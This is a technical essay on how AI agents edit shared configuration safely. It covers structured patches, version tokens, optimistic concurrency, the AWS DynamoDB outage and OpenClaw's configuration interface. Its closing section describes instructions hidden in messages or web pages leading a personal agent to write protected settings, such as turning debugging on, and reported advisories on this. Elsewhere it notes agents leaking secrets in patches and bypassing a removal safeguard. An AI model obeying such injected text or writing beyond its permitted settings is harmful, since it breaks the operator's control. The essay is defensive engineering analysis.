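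Weaker models benefit most when a program places the edit in the file. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 almost never produced a valid text edit in large files of R code. They were correct in nearly every run when review comments were attached to the relevant code and they only had to return the corrected functions. Two Claude models that returned only the corrected functions were correct every time, with or without the attached comments.

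In *BPMN Assistant*, Licardo, Tanković and Etinger (2026) found a similar pattern in 40 edits to business-process diagrams. The models either rewrote the diagram's XML or called functions such as `delete_element` and `move_element`. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 50% of the edits with the functions and 8% with XML, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 85% either way. The functions cut the average output from 2,630 tokens to 607, but their instructions and examples raised the input from 5,149 tokens to 22,071. The models that used functions also saw a simpler version of the diagram, so the functions may not explain all of the improvement.

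### Why a valid patch can still be wrong

A structured patch can be well-formed and still omit a change that the request implies. For example, setting a service's timeout to 60 seconds is of little use if the proxy in front of it still has a 50-second limit.

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) measured how well models find the other changes that a requested edit makes necessary. Each of the 120 test cases has a JSON document that a user and a model built up in conversation, followed by a request to change one thing. In one case, the user moves the start of a trip, and the model has to move every date defined relative to it. The models replied with JSON Patches. Given both the document and the conversation, six models produced exactly the right document in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini scored highest. With most methods, missed edits were the most common error, ahead of unnecessary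 edits and wrong values. Generating three patches and selecting one raised accuracy by 2.2% to 9.7%.

Some dependencies appeared only in the conversation, so Qwen3.5-122B got 81.7% right from the document alone and 90.3% when it also had the conversation. An agent that sees only a settings file is at the same disadvantage if the reason for a value is in an old message.

PatchOptic, the system that shows a model only part of the data and checks its JSON Patch before saving, addresses a different risk, that a patch does something forbidden. Bai and Cai tested it on PatchBench, a set of 46 cases they wrote in six fields, including finance, medicine and software. A verifier checks four things:

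- **Phase:** whether this step may act at this point in the workflow.
- **Scope:** whether the patch writes to, and copies from, permitted places only.
- **Schema:** whether the result has the required structure and types.
- **Invariants:** whether the declared rules still hold, such as keeping debugging off when the list contains an outside host.

Models that saw all the data often leaked protected information. GPT-5 mini did so in 26% to 32% of runs, compared with 0.2% under PatchOptic. Most of the improvement came from hiding unneeded data, which reduced leaks to 0.7% even without the verifier. The verifier mattered more for forbidden changes. Systems that checked phase and scope saved none, while those without these checks saved two or three per round of 46 cases with GPT-5 mini and five to nine with the weaker Mistral 7B.

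Checking where a patch writes isn't enough, because JSON Patch can copy a value from elsewhere in the document. Bai and Cai prepared nine patches that read hidden fields, including one that copied a secret deployment key into a public field. A system that checked only the phase and the destination accepted eight of them, while PatchOptic rejected all nine.

A patch can pass every check and still contain the wrong value, because the rules define which values are acceptable but don't include what the operator asked for. In one PatchBench case, a model gave a customer-support request the wrong risk label, but the patch was valid because the label was one of the permitted ones. If the rules allow any timeout from 1 to 120 seconds, a patch that sets it to 6 passes even if the operator asked for 60.

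Hiding data from the model can even encourage wrong values. In 24 of the cases, the verifier was supposed to reject the patch. With Mistral 7B, it rejected six per round when the model was given all the data but only three when the model was given part of it. When a value was hidden, the model often made up a substitute that the rules allowed. Exact copies of protected values in the wrongly accepted patches therefore fell from nine per round to none, but invented data ended up in the document. To catch a timeout of 6 when the operator meant 60, a system needs to get the intended value from another source, such as a form the operator filled in, or show the operator the change before saving it.

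### What do newer models change?

Newer models are better at reproducing text, but a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it copies a long file. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were far apart in the whole-file test, but *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports that they solved similar shares of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark (81.4% and 80.6%). For that benchmark, both models worked in GitHub's Copilot CLI, which has a tool for partial edits.

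Barbaste and colleagues suggest that stronger models also need less tolerance from their tools. Their example is Mistral Vibe, a coding agent that switched to strict exact matching between April and July 2026. But they also found that the earlier version used approximate matching only to write helpful error messages, never to apply an edit, which weakens the example.

As models make fewer copying errors, the unnecessary changes they make on purpose become a larger part of the problem. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the task's tests to see whether the code still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary by this measure, compared with 14% in patches by human developers. Under a stricter check of the code's behaviour, the agents' patches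 had the larger share of unnecessary blocks. Most of the unnecessary blocks weren't harmless, since 89% of those tested changed what the program did.

The study covers program code, but an agent could make the same mistake in configuration, for example by turning on debugging while it raises a timeout. Exact matching and span editing would both apply the extra edit. A scope check that permits changes only to `/timeout` would block it. Asking the model to check its own work is less dependable. When Goel and colleagues had agents review their own patches, the agents found only 36% of the unnecessary code, and about a third of what they marked for removal was needed.

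## How can a write be refused when the agent's reading is out of date?

An agent can make a correct one-line edit from an old copy of the settings document. A server can detect this if it gives each version of the document a version token, a number or hash that identifies that version. The agent receives the token when it reads the document and sends it back with its edit. The server then performs a conditional write, which takes effect only if the token still matches the current version.

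Version tokens are a form of optimistic concurrency control. Kung and Robinson proposed it in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981) as an alternative to locks for database transactions (groups of reads and writes that take effect completely or not at all). A lock makes other processes wait in case a conflict occurs. Under optimistic control, processes don't wait, and the database checks for conflicts at the end. Kung and Robinson argued that locks are often unnecessary. If two processes work at the same rate and each transaction uses one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions.

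In their design, a transaction that changes data has three phases:

1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs and makes its changes in private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the database compares everything the transaction has read with everything that other transactions have written since it began. If the two overlap, the transaction starts again from the beginning.
3. In the write phase, the private copies replace the shared data.

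Let *R* be the set of items the transaction has read, and let *W*ᵢ be the set that another transaction *i* wrote, where *i* finished after this one began. Validation succeeds if *R* ∩ *W*ᵢ = ∅ for every such *i*. An agent that reads all of `settings.json` has all three settings in *R*. The deployment script writes the host list, so the sets overlap and the agent has to start again. If the agent had read only the timeout, it could have proceeded without restarting.

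With a version token, the server can do this test with one comparison for the whole document. This works like a processor's compare-and-swap instruction, except that the server compares versions instead of contents. If the token is a number that rises with every write, the server can detect any change, even one that somebody has since undone. A hash doesn't reveal an undone change, but replacing the document then loses nothing because it is identical to the one the agent read.

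Agents can take a long time between reading a document and writing it back. Kung and Robinson expected very long read phases to be rare, so their database keeps only a limited record of past writes, and a transaction that outlasts the record fails validation automatically. A version token needs no such record, but a slow agent is still more likely than a fast script to find that the document has changed.

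### What should the agent do after a refusal?

In the running example, the agent and the script now both use conditional writes:

| Step | Request | Reply | Settings afterwards |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Agent reads the document | Text, version 1 | timeout 30; hosts a, b |
| 2 | Script adds `c.example` if the version is still 1 | Success, version 2 | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 3 | Agent sends its copy, with the timeout at 60, if the version is still 1 | Refusal | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
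| 4 | Agent reads the document again | Text, version 2 | timeout 30; hosts a, b, c |
| 5 | Agent changes the timeout in the new copy and sends it if the version is still 2 | Success, version 3 | timeout 60; hosts a, b, c |

A short program can do the agent's part:

```python
def set_timeout(seconds):
    for attempt in range(5):
        settings, token = read_settings()
        settings["timeout"] = seconds
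        if write_settings(settings, expected=token):
            return
    raise RuntimeError("The settings kept changing")
```

The position of the `read_settings` line matters. It's inside the loop, so each attempt applies the edit to the current document. A retry that reuses the old document goes wrong in one of two ways:

| Document in the retry | Token in the retry | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
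| Old | Old | The server refuses it every time |
| Old | New | The server accepts it, and `c.example` disappears |
| New, with the edit applied again | New | The server accepts it, and both changes survive |

http.dev's *if match* warns about the first mistake, which wastes time but does no damage. The second is worse. An agent that takes the refusal for a problem with the token may fetch a fresh one and attach it to its old text. The server can't detect this, because a token shows which version the client has seen and not which version the new text came from.

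Applying the edit again isn't always right either. If a colleague has raised the timeout to 90 seconds in the meantime, the program above lowers it to 60. That is correct if the operator wanted exactly 60. But if the operator wanted to stop slow requests from failing, 90 may already be enough, so the agent should look at the new value before deciding whether to change it.

Tokens also make it safe to repeat a write whose reply got lost. The first write has changed the version, so the server refuses the second. The agent then rereads the configuration and finds that the timeout is already 60. HTTP also allows the server to report success instead if the change appears to be in place already.

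How long a retry takes depends on what has to be repeated. The program above needs a few milliseconds, but a model that reads and reasons again may need minutes. If each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λT), as in the earlier calculation of collisions, the average number of attempts is e^(λT). With six other writes an hour, the average is 1.2 attempts if each takes two minutes, 2.7 if each takes ten minutes, and about 400 if each takes an hour. Kung and Robinson foresaw that a transaction might keep failing and never finish, so they proposed letting one that had failed repeatedly run with the whole database locked against other writers.

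### What happens if the request has no token?

Zheng and colleagues list several public interfaces that offer compare-and-swap, including HTTP and Kubernetes. Google Cloud's access policies have a similar check. All three accept some writes without a token, so the protection often depends on the client sending one.

| Interface | Token | Reply to an outdated token | Effect of leaving the token out |
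| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| HTTP | `ETag`, which the client returns in the `If-Match` header | 412 Precondition Failed | The server usually replaces the document, but may answer 428 |
| Kubernetes update | `resourceVersion`, in the object's metadata | 409 Conflict | The server replaces many built-in kinds of object, but refuses updates to custom resources |
| Google Cloud access policy | `etag`, in the policy | 409, with the error `ABORTED` | The service replaces the policy |

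In HTTP, the agent's request in step 3 would look like this:

```http
PUT /settings HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "v1"
Content-Type: application/json

{"timeout": 60, "allowed_hosts": ["a.example", "b.example"], "debug": false}
```

*Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) gives preventing lost updates as a purpose of conditional requests. A server can require them by rejecting any write that lacks a condition with status 428, Precondition Required. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines this status mainly to prevent lost updates, and recommends that the reply explain how to resubmit the request. This suits an agent, which can read the explanation and act on it. But servers don't have to use status 428, so a client can't rely on the server to stop it from overwriting somebody else's change.

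Sending a token doesn't guarantee that the server checks it. The current HTTP standard requires a server to evaluate `If-Match` before it carries out the request. In a message on the HTTP working group's mailing list, Thomson (2025) quotes a Microsoft developer who asked whether this applies only to servers that choose to support the header. Strauss explained on the same list that a server may ignore `If-Match` for any resource that has no ETag, though a strict server could refuse the request with a 412 error. A success message therefore doesn't prove that the server compared the token. A developer can test this by sending a write with a wrong token to a test copy of the document and checking that the server refuses it.

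If two agents both find that no settings document exists, each may try to create one, and the second write would overwrite the first. An agent can prevent this by sending the header `If-None-Match: *` with its write, which makes the server refuse the write if the document already exists.

Kubernetes lets a client replace some objects, including the `aws-auth` ConfigMap that used to control access to Amazon's clusters, without sending a version token. If two agents each read the ConfigMap, add a role and send the whole object back with its `resourceVersion` (the token), the second gets a conflict and can try again. An agent that writes the YAML from scratch, or starts from a file in a repository, may well omit `resourceVersion`, and its update then deletes the other agent's role. A Kubernetes patch normally needs no token, but a client can include one if the edit depends on the rest of the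 object staying the same.

Google Cloud's newer policy format allows conditions on access, such as an expiry date. If a client using the older format leaves out the token, called an `etag`, it can overwrite such a policy and remove every condition in it, so access that was due to expire becomes permanent. The agent platform OpenClaw requires a token for changes to an existing configuration, in the form of a hash called `baseHash`.

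### Why must the check be part of the write?

A tool could read the version, compare it with the agent's token and then save the new document in a separate step. This leaves a gap. If the comparison succeeds and the script adds `c.example` a millisecond later, the tool still deletes the new host when it saves. Kung and Robinson therefore put validation and writing in one critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction can run at a time. In a database, a single statement can do the same job:

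```sql
UPDATE configs
SET body = :new_text, version = version + 1
WHERE name = 'settings' AND version = 1;
```

If the version is no longer 1, the statement changes no rows, and the tool reports that it refused the write. Ordinary file systems have no call that replaces a file only if its contents are unchanged. A tool that edits `settings.json` directly therefore has to hold a lock while it compares versions and saves the file, and every other writer has to use the same lock.

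The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, in which an old DNS plan replaced a newer one, shows what can happen when a program writes long after checking that its data is current. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that managed DynamoDB's network addresses. A Planner regularly produced plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, running independently in different data-centre zones, applied the plans to one endpoint after another. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

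The failure took five steps:

1. The first Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer than the last one, and began applying it. Unusually long delays then forced it to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than its own.
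4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had succeeded long before and no longer meant anything.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the endpoint disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to intervene. DynamoDB had errors from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:40 a.m., and services that depended on it had problems until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning it back on.

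Each Enactor made its changes through transactions, so no reader could find a half-written plan. But the transactions didn't require the plan being written to be newer than the current one. If they had, the write of the old plan would have failed at step 4. If the deletion had also required that the plan not be in use, the addresses would have stayed in place at step 5.

AI agents leave such gaps in much of their ordinary work. *Mind the Gap* examined 66 office tasks that need at least two tool calls, in simulated banking, travel, messaging and workspace applications. The researchers judged by hand that 56 of them contained a point at which the agent relies on something it read earlier and that could have changed since. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

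- **Rewriting the request**, to steer the agent away from plans with such gaps, reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls**, to stop risky pairs, caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model doesn't have to think between the calls, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

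With all three together, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is far below 55 in 66, probably because the combined test relied on the automatic monitor, which misses most cases.

Fusing tools worked best, but it still left a gap of 0.07 seconds between the check and the write. That is short enough to make collisions with an unrelated script that writes six times an hour very rare. However, an attacker who can time a change, or a delay like the one at AWS, could still fall in that gap. A conditional write leaves no such gap. The study measured only the gaps, not successful attacks, and its tasks didn't include editing shared configuration files.

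There is still little research on this problem in agents. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. One of them, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), studies web-browsing agents that plan an action on a page and carry it out after the page has changed.

### Should every change block the write?

A version check can be too strict, as the data snapshot example showed. Zheng and colleagues built a test system, ShiftGuard, to measure how often different checks stop harmful writes and how often they block harmless ones.

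ShiftGuard has sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting somebody a role. Each comes with paired races, in which another process either makes the planned action unsafe, for example by withdrawing an approval, or makes a harmless change, such as adding an audit entry. The tests ran on a real PostgreSQL database, and the main experiment timed each change for the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write wherever there was a gap. Every method was tested on the same 3,520 scripted decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change and 1,600 a harmless one.

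| Method | Unsafe writes, out of all decisions | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Refuse if the action's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

In the worst case for timing, the separate check did no better than no check, and 45.5% corresponds to all 1,600 harmful changes. The check was much better than nothing in normal conditions, when other processes wrote at random moments. It then let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts in the busiest setting.

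The last method includes the action's safety conditions in the database statement. For example, a statement that puts a data snapshot into use requires that the snapshot has passed validation, that policy allows its use and that nobody has already put it into use. A new audit entry doesn't affect these conditions, so it doesn't block the write. Similarly, a statement can change the timeout to 60 only if it is still 30, much like the `test` operation in JSON Patch.

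This precision depends on the write being small. ShiftGuard's operations change only the fields they need. A whole-document write still needs the strict version check, so an agent has to send a patch to use the more permissive one.

Safety conditions also protect only against problems that somebody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues prepared five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover:

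| Planned action | What changed before the write | Safety conditions | Version check |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Grant a role | The approval expired | Missed it | Stopped it |
| Put a snapshot into use | A newer snapshot came into use | Missed it | Stopped it |
| Replace a credential | Another replacement was under way | Missed it | Stopped it |
| Delete a file | A new job began to refer to it | Missed it | Missed it |
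| Add workers to a job | The quota ran out | Missed it | Missed it |

The version check stopped the first three because each change also altered the record's version, even though nobody had written a rule about those changes. It missed the other two because the new reference and the quota were stored in other tables.

Requiring that the file have no references only partly solved the deletion problem. It worked if the new reference was already in the database when the deletion began. If the two overlapped, the deletion could check data from just before the reference appeared, and it went wrong in all 100 trials. Deletion became safe only when both processes had to lock the file's record first. The median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, a negligible increase compared with a model's inference time.

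### Who should keep the token?

If a tool gives the model a version token to send back, the model has to copy it correctly. ShiftGuard tested this with 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the database checked the version the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. When the surrounding program supplied the version it had recorded during the read, no decisions did.

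Most of the failures came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. For example, it might read version 17 but write 18. If another process then withdrew the approval, which moved the record to version 18, the number would match and the write would go through. Llama-3.2-3B did about as badly in a separate run. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the version number much more reliably, with unsafe writes in at most 1.1% of decisions.

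All the models were open and ran in compressed form, and the largest had 31 billion parameters, so the 4.9% is weak evidence about the best current models. But there is no reason to have any model handle the token, because the program that runs the agent can store it with each read and attach it to the next write. The stored token must belong to the version the model saw. If the program rereads `settings.json` in the background and keeps the newer token without showing the model the newer text, it repeats the mistake of sending an old document with a new token.

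The wording of a refusal also affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues took 1,839 cases in which a harmful change had made the action unsafe, so the right response was to give up, and varied the message:

| What the model learned from the refusal | Tried the unsafe action again |
| :-- | --: |
| The version has changed, with data from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
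| A safety condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, and the value that broke it | 1.6% |

The database would have refused these repeated attempts too, so a better message reduces wasted work but doesn't replace the check. For `settings.json`, a useful refusal would include the current text and show that somebody has added `c.example` since the agent read the file.

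### What if something else the agent read has changed?

A token for one document doesn't protect a decision that depends on another. Suppose the agent reads in `settings.json` that the service times out after 60 seconds, and decides to set the timeout of the proxy in front of it to 70 seconds, in a separate file. If a colleague raises the service's timeout to 90 seconds before the agent writes, the token for the proxy's file still matches. The write succeeds, and the proxy now times out before the service does.

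*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* describes STORM, a system that covers such cases by refusing a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. In the example, it would refuse the edit to the proxy's file. The agent then receives the current text of the file it wanted to change, any differences from what it read, and a list of the other files that have changed since it read them. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

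The researchers tested STORM on sixteen Python libraries with their code removed, which agents had to rewrite so that the original tests would pass. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four agents writing code in parallel:

| Arrangement | Average pass rate per library | Share of all tests passed |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Several agents with separate copies, merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% |
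| Several agents told to keep to their own files | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| STORM without explanatory comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |

The comments in the last two rows are notes that agents leave in the code to explain the purpose of each change. They account for most of STORM's advantage over separate copies. Without them, the version checks raised the share of all tests passed by only two percentage points. The results also varied by model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed more tests overall than a single agent, but the single agent had the better average per library.

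STORM checks only writes that go through its own editing tool, so if an agent changes `settings.json` with a shell command, STORM can only detect the change afterwards. It also treats each file as a unit, so two agents that change different settings in the same file will block each other. A settings file that agents change often would cause many such refusals, and every file an agent reads adds another possible cause of refusal.

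*S-Bus* applies the same idea to documents on a server, and the agent needs no special tools. The agent identifies itself when it requests a document over HTTP, and the server logs which version it sent. When the agent later writes to any document, the server checks the log and refuses the write with a 409 error if another document the agent read has since changed. The agent doesn't have to declare what it relied on or handle tokens for documents it only reads.

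The check worked reliably in tests. When agents competed for the same documents, S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, together refused 427,308 conflicting writes and let no corrupting write through. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/*n*, the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Here that limit is about seven in a million. In a separate planning task, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated view with the check off, compared with none of 638 with it on.

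Better consistency didn't always lead to better work. When each agent had its own document and only read the others, a language model judge rated the results coherent whether or not the agents had used outdated information. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, the results contradicted themselves in every run with the check and in 85.6% of runs without it. Without the check, later writes had erased some of the contradictions along with the earlier agents' work. Likewise, if two agents disagree about the right timeout, a version check makes the second agent read the first one's value but doesn't settle which value is right.

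The server's log is also incomplete. In the main test, only 26.1% of the documents an agent referred to in a given step were ones it had requested in that step. It knew the others from earlier in the conversation. Keeping the log for a whole session covers many of these, but according to the paper, it can still capture less than 70% of genuine dependencies. If an agent learns the service's timeout from a colleague's message and never requests `settings.json`, the log has no entry for that file, and the server will accept the wrong proxy limit.

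## How did one agent platform rebuild its configuration interface?

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A long-running program called the gateway connects these services to one or more agents. The gateway reads its settings from one file, `openclaw.json`, which lists the phone numbers the agent accepts messages from, the agents, and the folder each one works in. The agent has a tool that changes these settings, so it can reconfigure the program that runs it. The operator, plugins and other agents may also change the file.

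The project ran into many of the faults described so far, and its public records date most of the repairs.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| :-- | :-- |
| 8 January | `config.apply` replaces the whole configuration |
| 15 January | `config.patch` changes part of it, and writes to an existing configuration need a hash |
| 24 January | The agent's own tool gains `config.patch` |
| Mid-February | Patches match list entries by `id`, first with a gap and then without it |
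| April | The agent may change only a short list of settings |
| May | One piece of code puts simultaneous changes in order |

Willison (2026) reports that the first commit was made on 25 November 2025 and that 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits less than three months later. Code that changes this fast may well have more faults than most, so its history is useful evidence of what can go wrong but may overstate how often that happens.

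### From replacing the file to patching it

The first call, `config.apply`, takes a complete configuration as text, validates it, saves it and restarts the gateway. The example request in OpenClaw's *Configuration* (2025) contains a single setting, the agents' working folder. Sending that request to a gateway already in use would erase all its other settings. On 25 January the developers added a warning that the call replaces the entire configuration, and advised users to keep a backup.

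`config.patch` follows the rules of JSON Merge Patch, but the gateway rejects any patch containing a setting it doesn't recognise, such as the misspelt key `timout`. The command-line equivalent, `config set`, should also leave other settings unchanged. A test in OpenClaw's *config cli.test* sets one value in a file and checks that the other keys are still there.

For nine days, other programs could send configuration patches but the agent could not. Its tool could write settings only through `config.apply`, so the model had to reproduce the whole configuration to change one value. OpenClaw's *feat(gateway-tool): add config.patch action for safe partial config updates* let the agent send patches too. It also rewrote the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call, to recommend `config.patch` for partial updates and `config.apply` only for replacing the whole configuration.

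### A hash from the wrong read

The hash, `baseHash`, is a version token that a client gets from `config.get` and sends back with its change. The client can omit it only on the first write, when no file exists yet.

The agent's tool weakened this protection. If the model left out the hash, the January version of the tool called `config.get` itself and attached the hash it returned.

| Time | Event | Current hash |
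| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10:00 | The agent reads the configuration | h1 |
| 10:01 | The operator adds a phone number | h2 |
| 10:02 | The agent sends a patch without a hash | h2 |
| A moment later | The tool fetches h2 and attaches it, and the gateway accepts the patch | h3 |

Here the tool itself sends a change based on an old reading of the configuration along with a new token, so the check catches only changes made between the tool's two calls. This does little harm when a patch sets a single value, but a patch that contained the old list of phone numbers would have removed the operator's new number.

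### How an update to one agent could delete the others

OpenClaw originally kept its agents in a list, and a merge patch replaces lists whole. One of the project's tests has a gateway with four agents, called `main`, `ota`, `trading` and `codex`. A patch gives `main` a new model, roughly like this:

```json
{"agents": {"list": [{"id": "main", "model": "new-model"}]}}
```

Under the January rules, this patch deletes the other three agents. It also removes the working folder and default-agent status from `main`, because the patch omits both. A current hash doesn't prevent this, because the gateway is applying the merge-patch rules correctly.

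OpenClaw's *chore (changelog): document config.patch agents.list merge hardening* records the first repair, which made the gateway match entries by `id`. The gateway merges each entry in the patch with the existing entry that has the same `id`, or adds it to the end of the list if the `id` is new. In the example, `main` gets its new model and keeps everything else, and the other agents don't change.

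But the merge worked only if every entry, in both the old list and the patch, had an `id`. A single patch entry without one made the gateway go back to replacing the whole list. OpenClaw's *fix(config): prevent config.patch from destroying arrays when patch entries lack id* removed that condition for the patch. The merge now adds entries without an `id` to the end. For a gateway with two agents, `primary` and `secondary`, the three versions of the rule produce these lists:

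| Patch | January rule | First repair | Second repair |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `primary` with a new folder | `primary` | `primary`, `secondary` | `primary`, `secondary` |
| The same, plus an entry without an `id` | `primary`, new entry | `primary`, new entry | `primary`, `secondary`, new entry |

The gateway still has to validate the list before saving it. A test added with the second repair sends the patch in the bottom row and checks that the gateway rejects it as invalid and leaves the saved configuration unchanged. The older rule would have produced a list with the same incomplete entry, so validation would probably have rejected that list too. The second repair removed a dangerous fallback, but neither the test nor the changelog shows that anyone ever lost an agent because of it.

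OpenClaw has since given each agent its own key, such as `agents.entries.main`. The same layout would have protected the hosts in `settings.json`. A patch can now delete an agent by setting its key to null, and any agents not in the patch stay in the configuration.

### Making deletions explicit

Phone numbers and host names are plain text with no `id` to match, so a patch to a list of them still replaces the whole list. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes a later safeguard. The gateway rejects a patch that would remove existing entries from a list unless the request gives that list's exact path in the `replacePaths` field.

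Suppose the gateway held the host list from `settings.json`, and the agent wanted to add `d.example` to the two hosts it had read earlier, a and b. The result of sending a, b and d without `replacePaths` depends on what has happened to the list since:

| Hosts now | What changed after the agent's read | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| a, b | Nothing | The gateway accepts the patch |
| a, b, c | The script added `c.example` | The gateway rejects it, because c would disappear |
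| a | The operator removed `b.example` after an attack | The removal check passes, and b would return to the list |

The check detects only removals, so an old list can still bring back a host that somebody deleted. The hash prevents this if it comes from the agent's own read.

OpenClaw introduced the removal check for truncated snapshots, which the hash does not catch. An agent that receives only 200 of 500 hosts and sends those back may still have a current hash, but the gateway rejects the patch because it would remove the other 300.

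A general permission, such as a parent object's path or a wildcard, doesn't authorise removals from the lists inside that object.

| Intended change | Path required in `replacePaths` |
| :-- | :-- |
| Remove one skill from the agent `main` | `agents.entries.main.skills` |
| Delete `main`, which has a list of skills | `agents.entries.main.skills`, even if the list is empty |
| Remove an input type from a model in a custom provider's list | `models.providers.custom.models[].input` |

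An agent can still defeat this safeguard by adding the path as soon as it gets the refusal, without checking which entries would be deleted. If the list was truncated, that would still delete the 300 hosts.

### Masked secrets and a list of what changed

`config.get` also masks passwords and similar values. When a client sends the configuration back, the gateway replaces the masks with the real secrets before saving.

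Deciding what to hide was harder. The software judged this partly by the names of the settings, so it hid `maxTokens`, which limits the length of a model's output and has nothing to do with access tokens. A user who read the configuration and sent it back could then get a validation error, because the mask had replaced a number. OpenClaw (2026) fixed this in version 2026.2.12 but needed a further fix in 2026.2.15 for `maxTokens` and for settings that hold the path to a password file. Sending back a masked password would be worse, because it would pass validation.

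The gateway saves a value the client supplied, even if it equals the default. Unlike the Kilo Code CLI, it doesn't write other defaults into the file.

After a successful patch, the reply includes `changedPaths`, a list of the settings whose effective values changed. The list gives only their paths, not their values, so it exposes no secrets. An agent that meant to raise only the timeout can check that the list has one path. If it had sent its whole outdated copy as a patch, the list would also show the other settings it had overwritten. The agent can therefore notice an unintended change immediately, but the gateway has already saved it.

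### Saved, but not yet in effect

The gateway can keep using a setting's old value after the new one is saved to the file. `config.set` confirms only that the gateway has saved the change. For settings that can change without a restart, `config.apply` and `config.patch` wait until the running gateway uses the new values. This can take a while because a chat channel may postpone its reload until it has finished other work.

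If the gateway saves a change but can't apply it, it returns an error, with a copy of the saved configuration and its hash when these are available. Suppose the file now has a timeout of 60 but the gateway still uses 30. If the agent sends the same patch again, the gateway may find nothing to change in the file and report success with an empty list of changes, without trying to apply the setting. If the agent stops there, the gateway keeps using 30. The original error message specifies whether to use `config.apply` or restart the gateway.

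Each restart interrupts every agent on the gateway. An earlier version of the documentation, also called *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, lists a limit of 30 calls a minute per client for each kind of write. The gateway combines restart requests and waits at least 30 seconds between restarts, so an agent that sends ten patches in a row doesn't cause ten restarts.

### Writers that bypass the gateway

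A hash check in the gateway can't protect the file from a text editor or a plugin that writes to it directly. In version 2026.5.12, OpenClaw (2026) moved the handling of configuration changes into one place, which processes them one at a time. When two commands collide, OpenClaw can reapply a safe change to the newer configuration, so commands no longer need their own retry loops. The release also added the plugin's name to warnings about plugins that write settings the old way.

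In case damage still gets through, the gateway keeps a copy of the last configuration with which it started successfully. If the file later fails validation or shrinks sharply, OpenClaw sets the damaged file aside and restores that copy. It also warns the agent at its next turn, since the agent might otherwise overwrite the restored file with its own outdated version. The size check catches a file that has lost most of its contents but not a list that has lost one host, and it can raise false alarms. Version 2026.5.12 fixed a problem in which a drop in the file's size blocked software updates.

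Adding a patch call did not fix all of OpenClaw's configuration problems, since most of the later repairs concern lists, masks and writers outside the interface. It is impossible to tell which repair prevented the most damage, because nobody counted the losses before and after, and several changes came within weeks of each other. A platform with fewer lists, or one whose agents never see a truncated configuration, might not need the same rules.

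### A precise write can still be unauthorised

A patch can pass every check described above even if the operator never wanted the change. For example, an agent might send `{"debug": true}` with a current hash. This patch changes one recognised setting, removes nothing from any list and takes effect at once. A personal agent reads messages and web pages written by other people, and instructions hidden in them can lead it to request such a change.

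Two advisories, the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) and *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), reported that the agent could write to protected settings. OpenClaw replaced its list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

OpenClaw lets the agent change only the settings on a permitted list, which covers a few prompt and model settings and the rules for whether the agent must be mentioned before it answers in a group chat. The agent can't change a newly added setting until a developer permits it. If OpenClaw listed forbidden settings instead, developers would have to update the list whenever a release added a setting that the agent shouldn't change.

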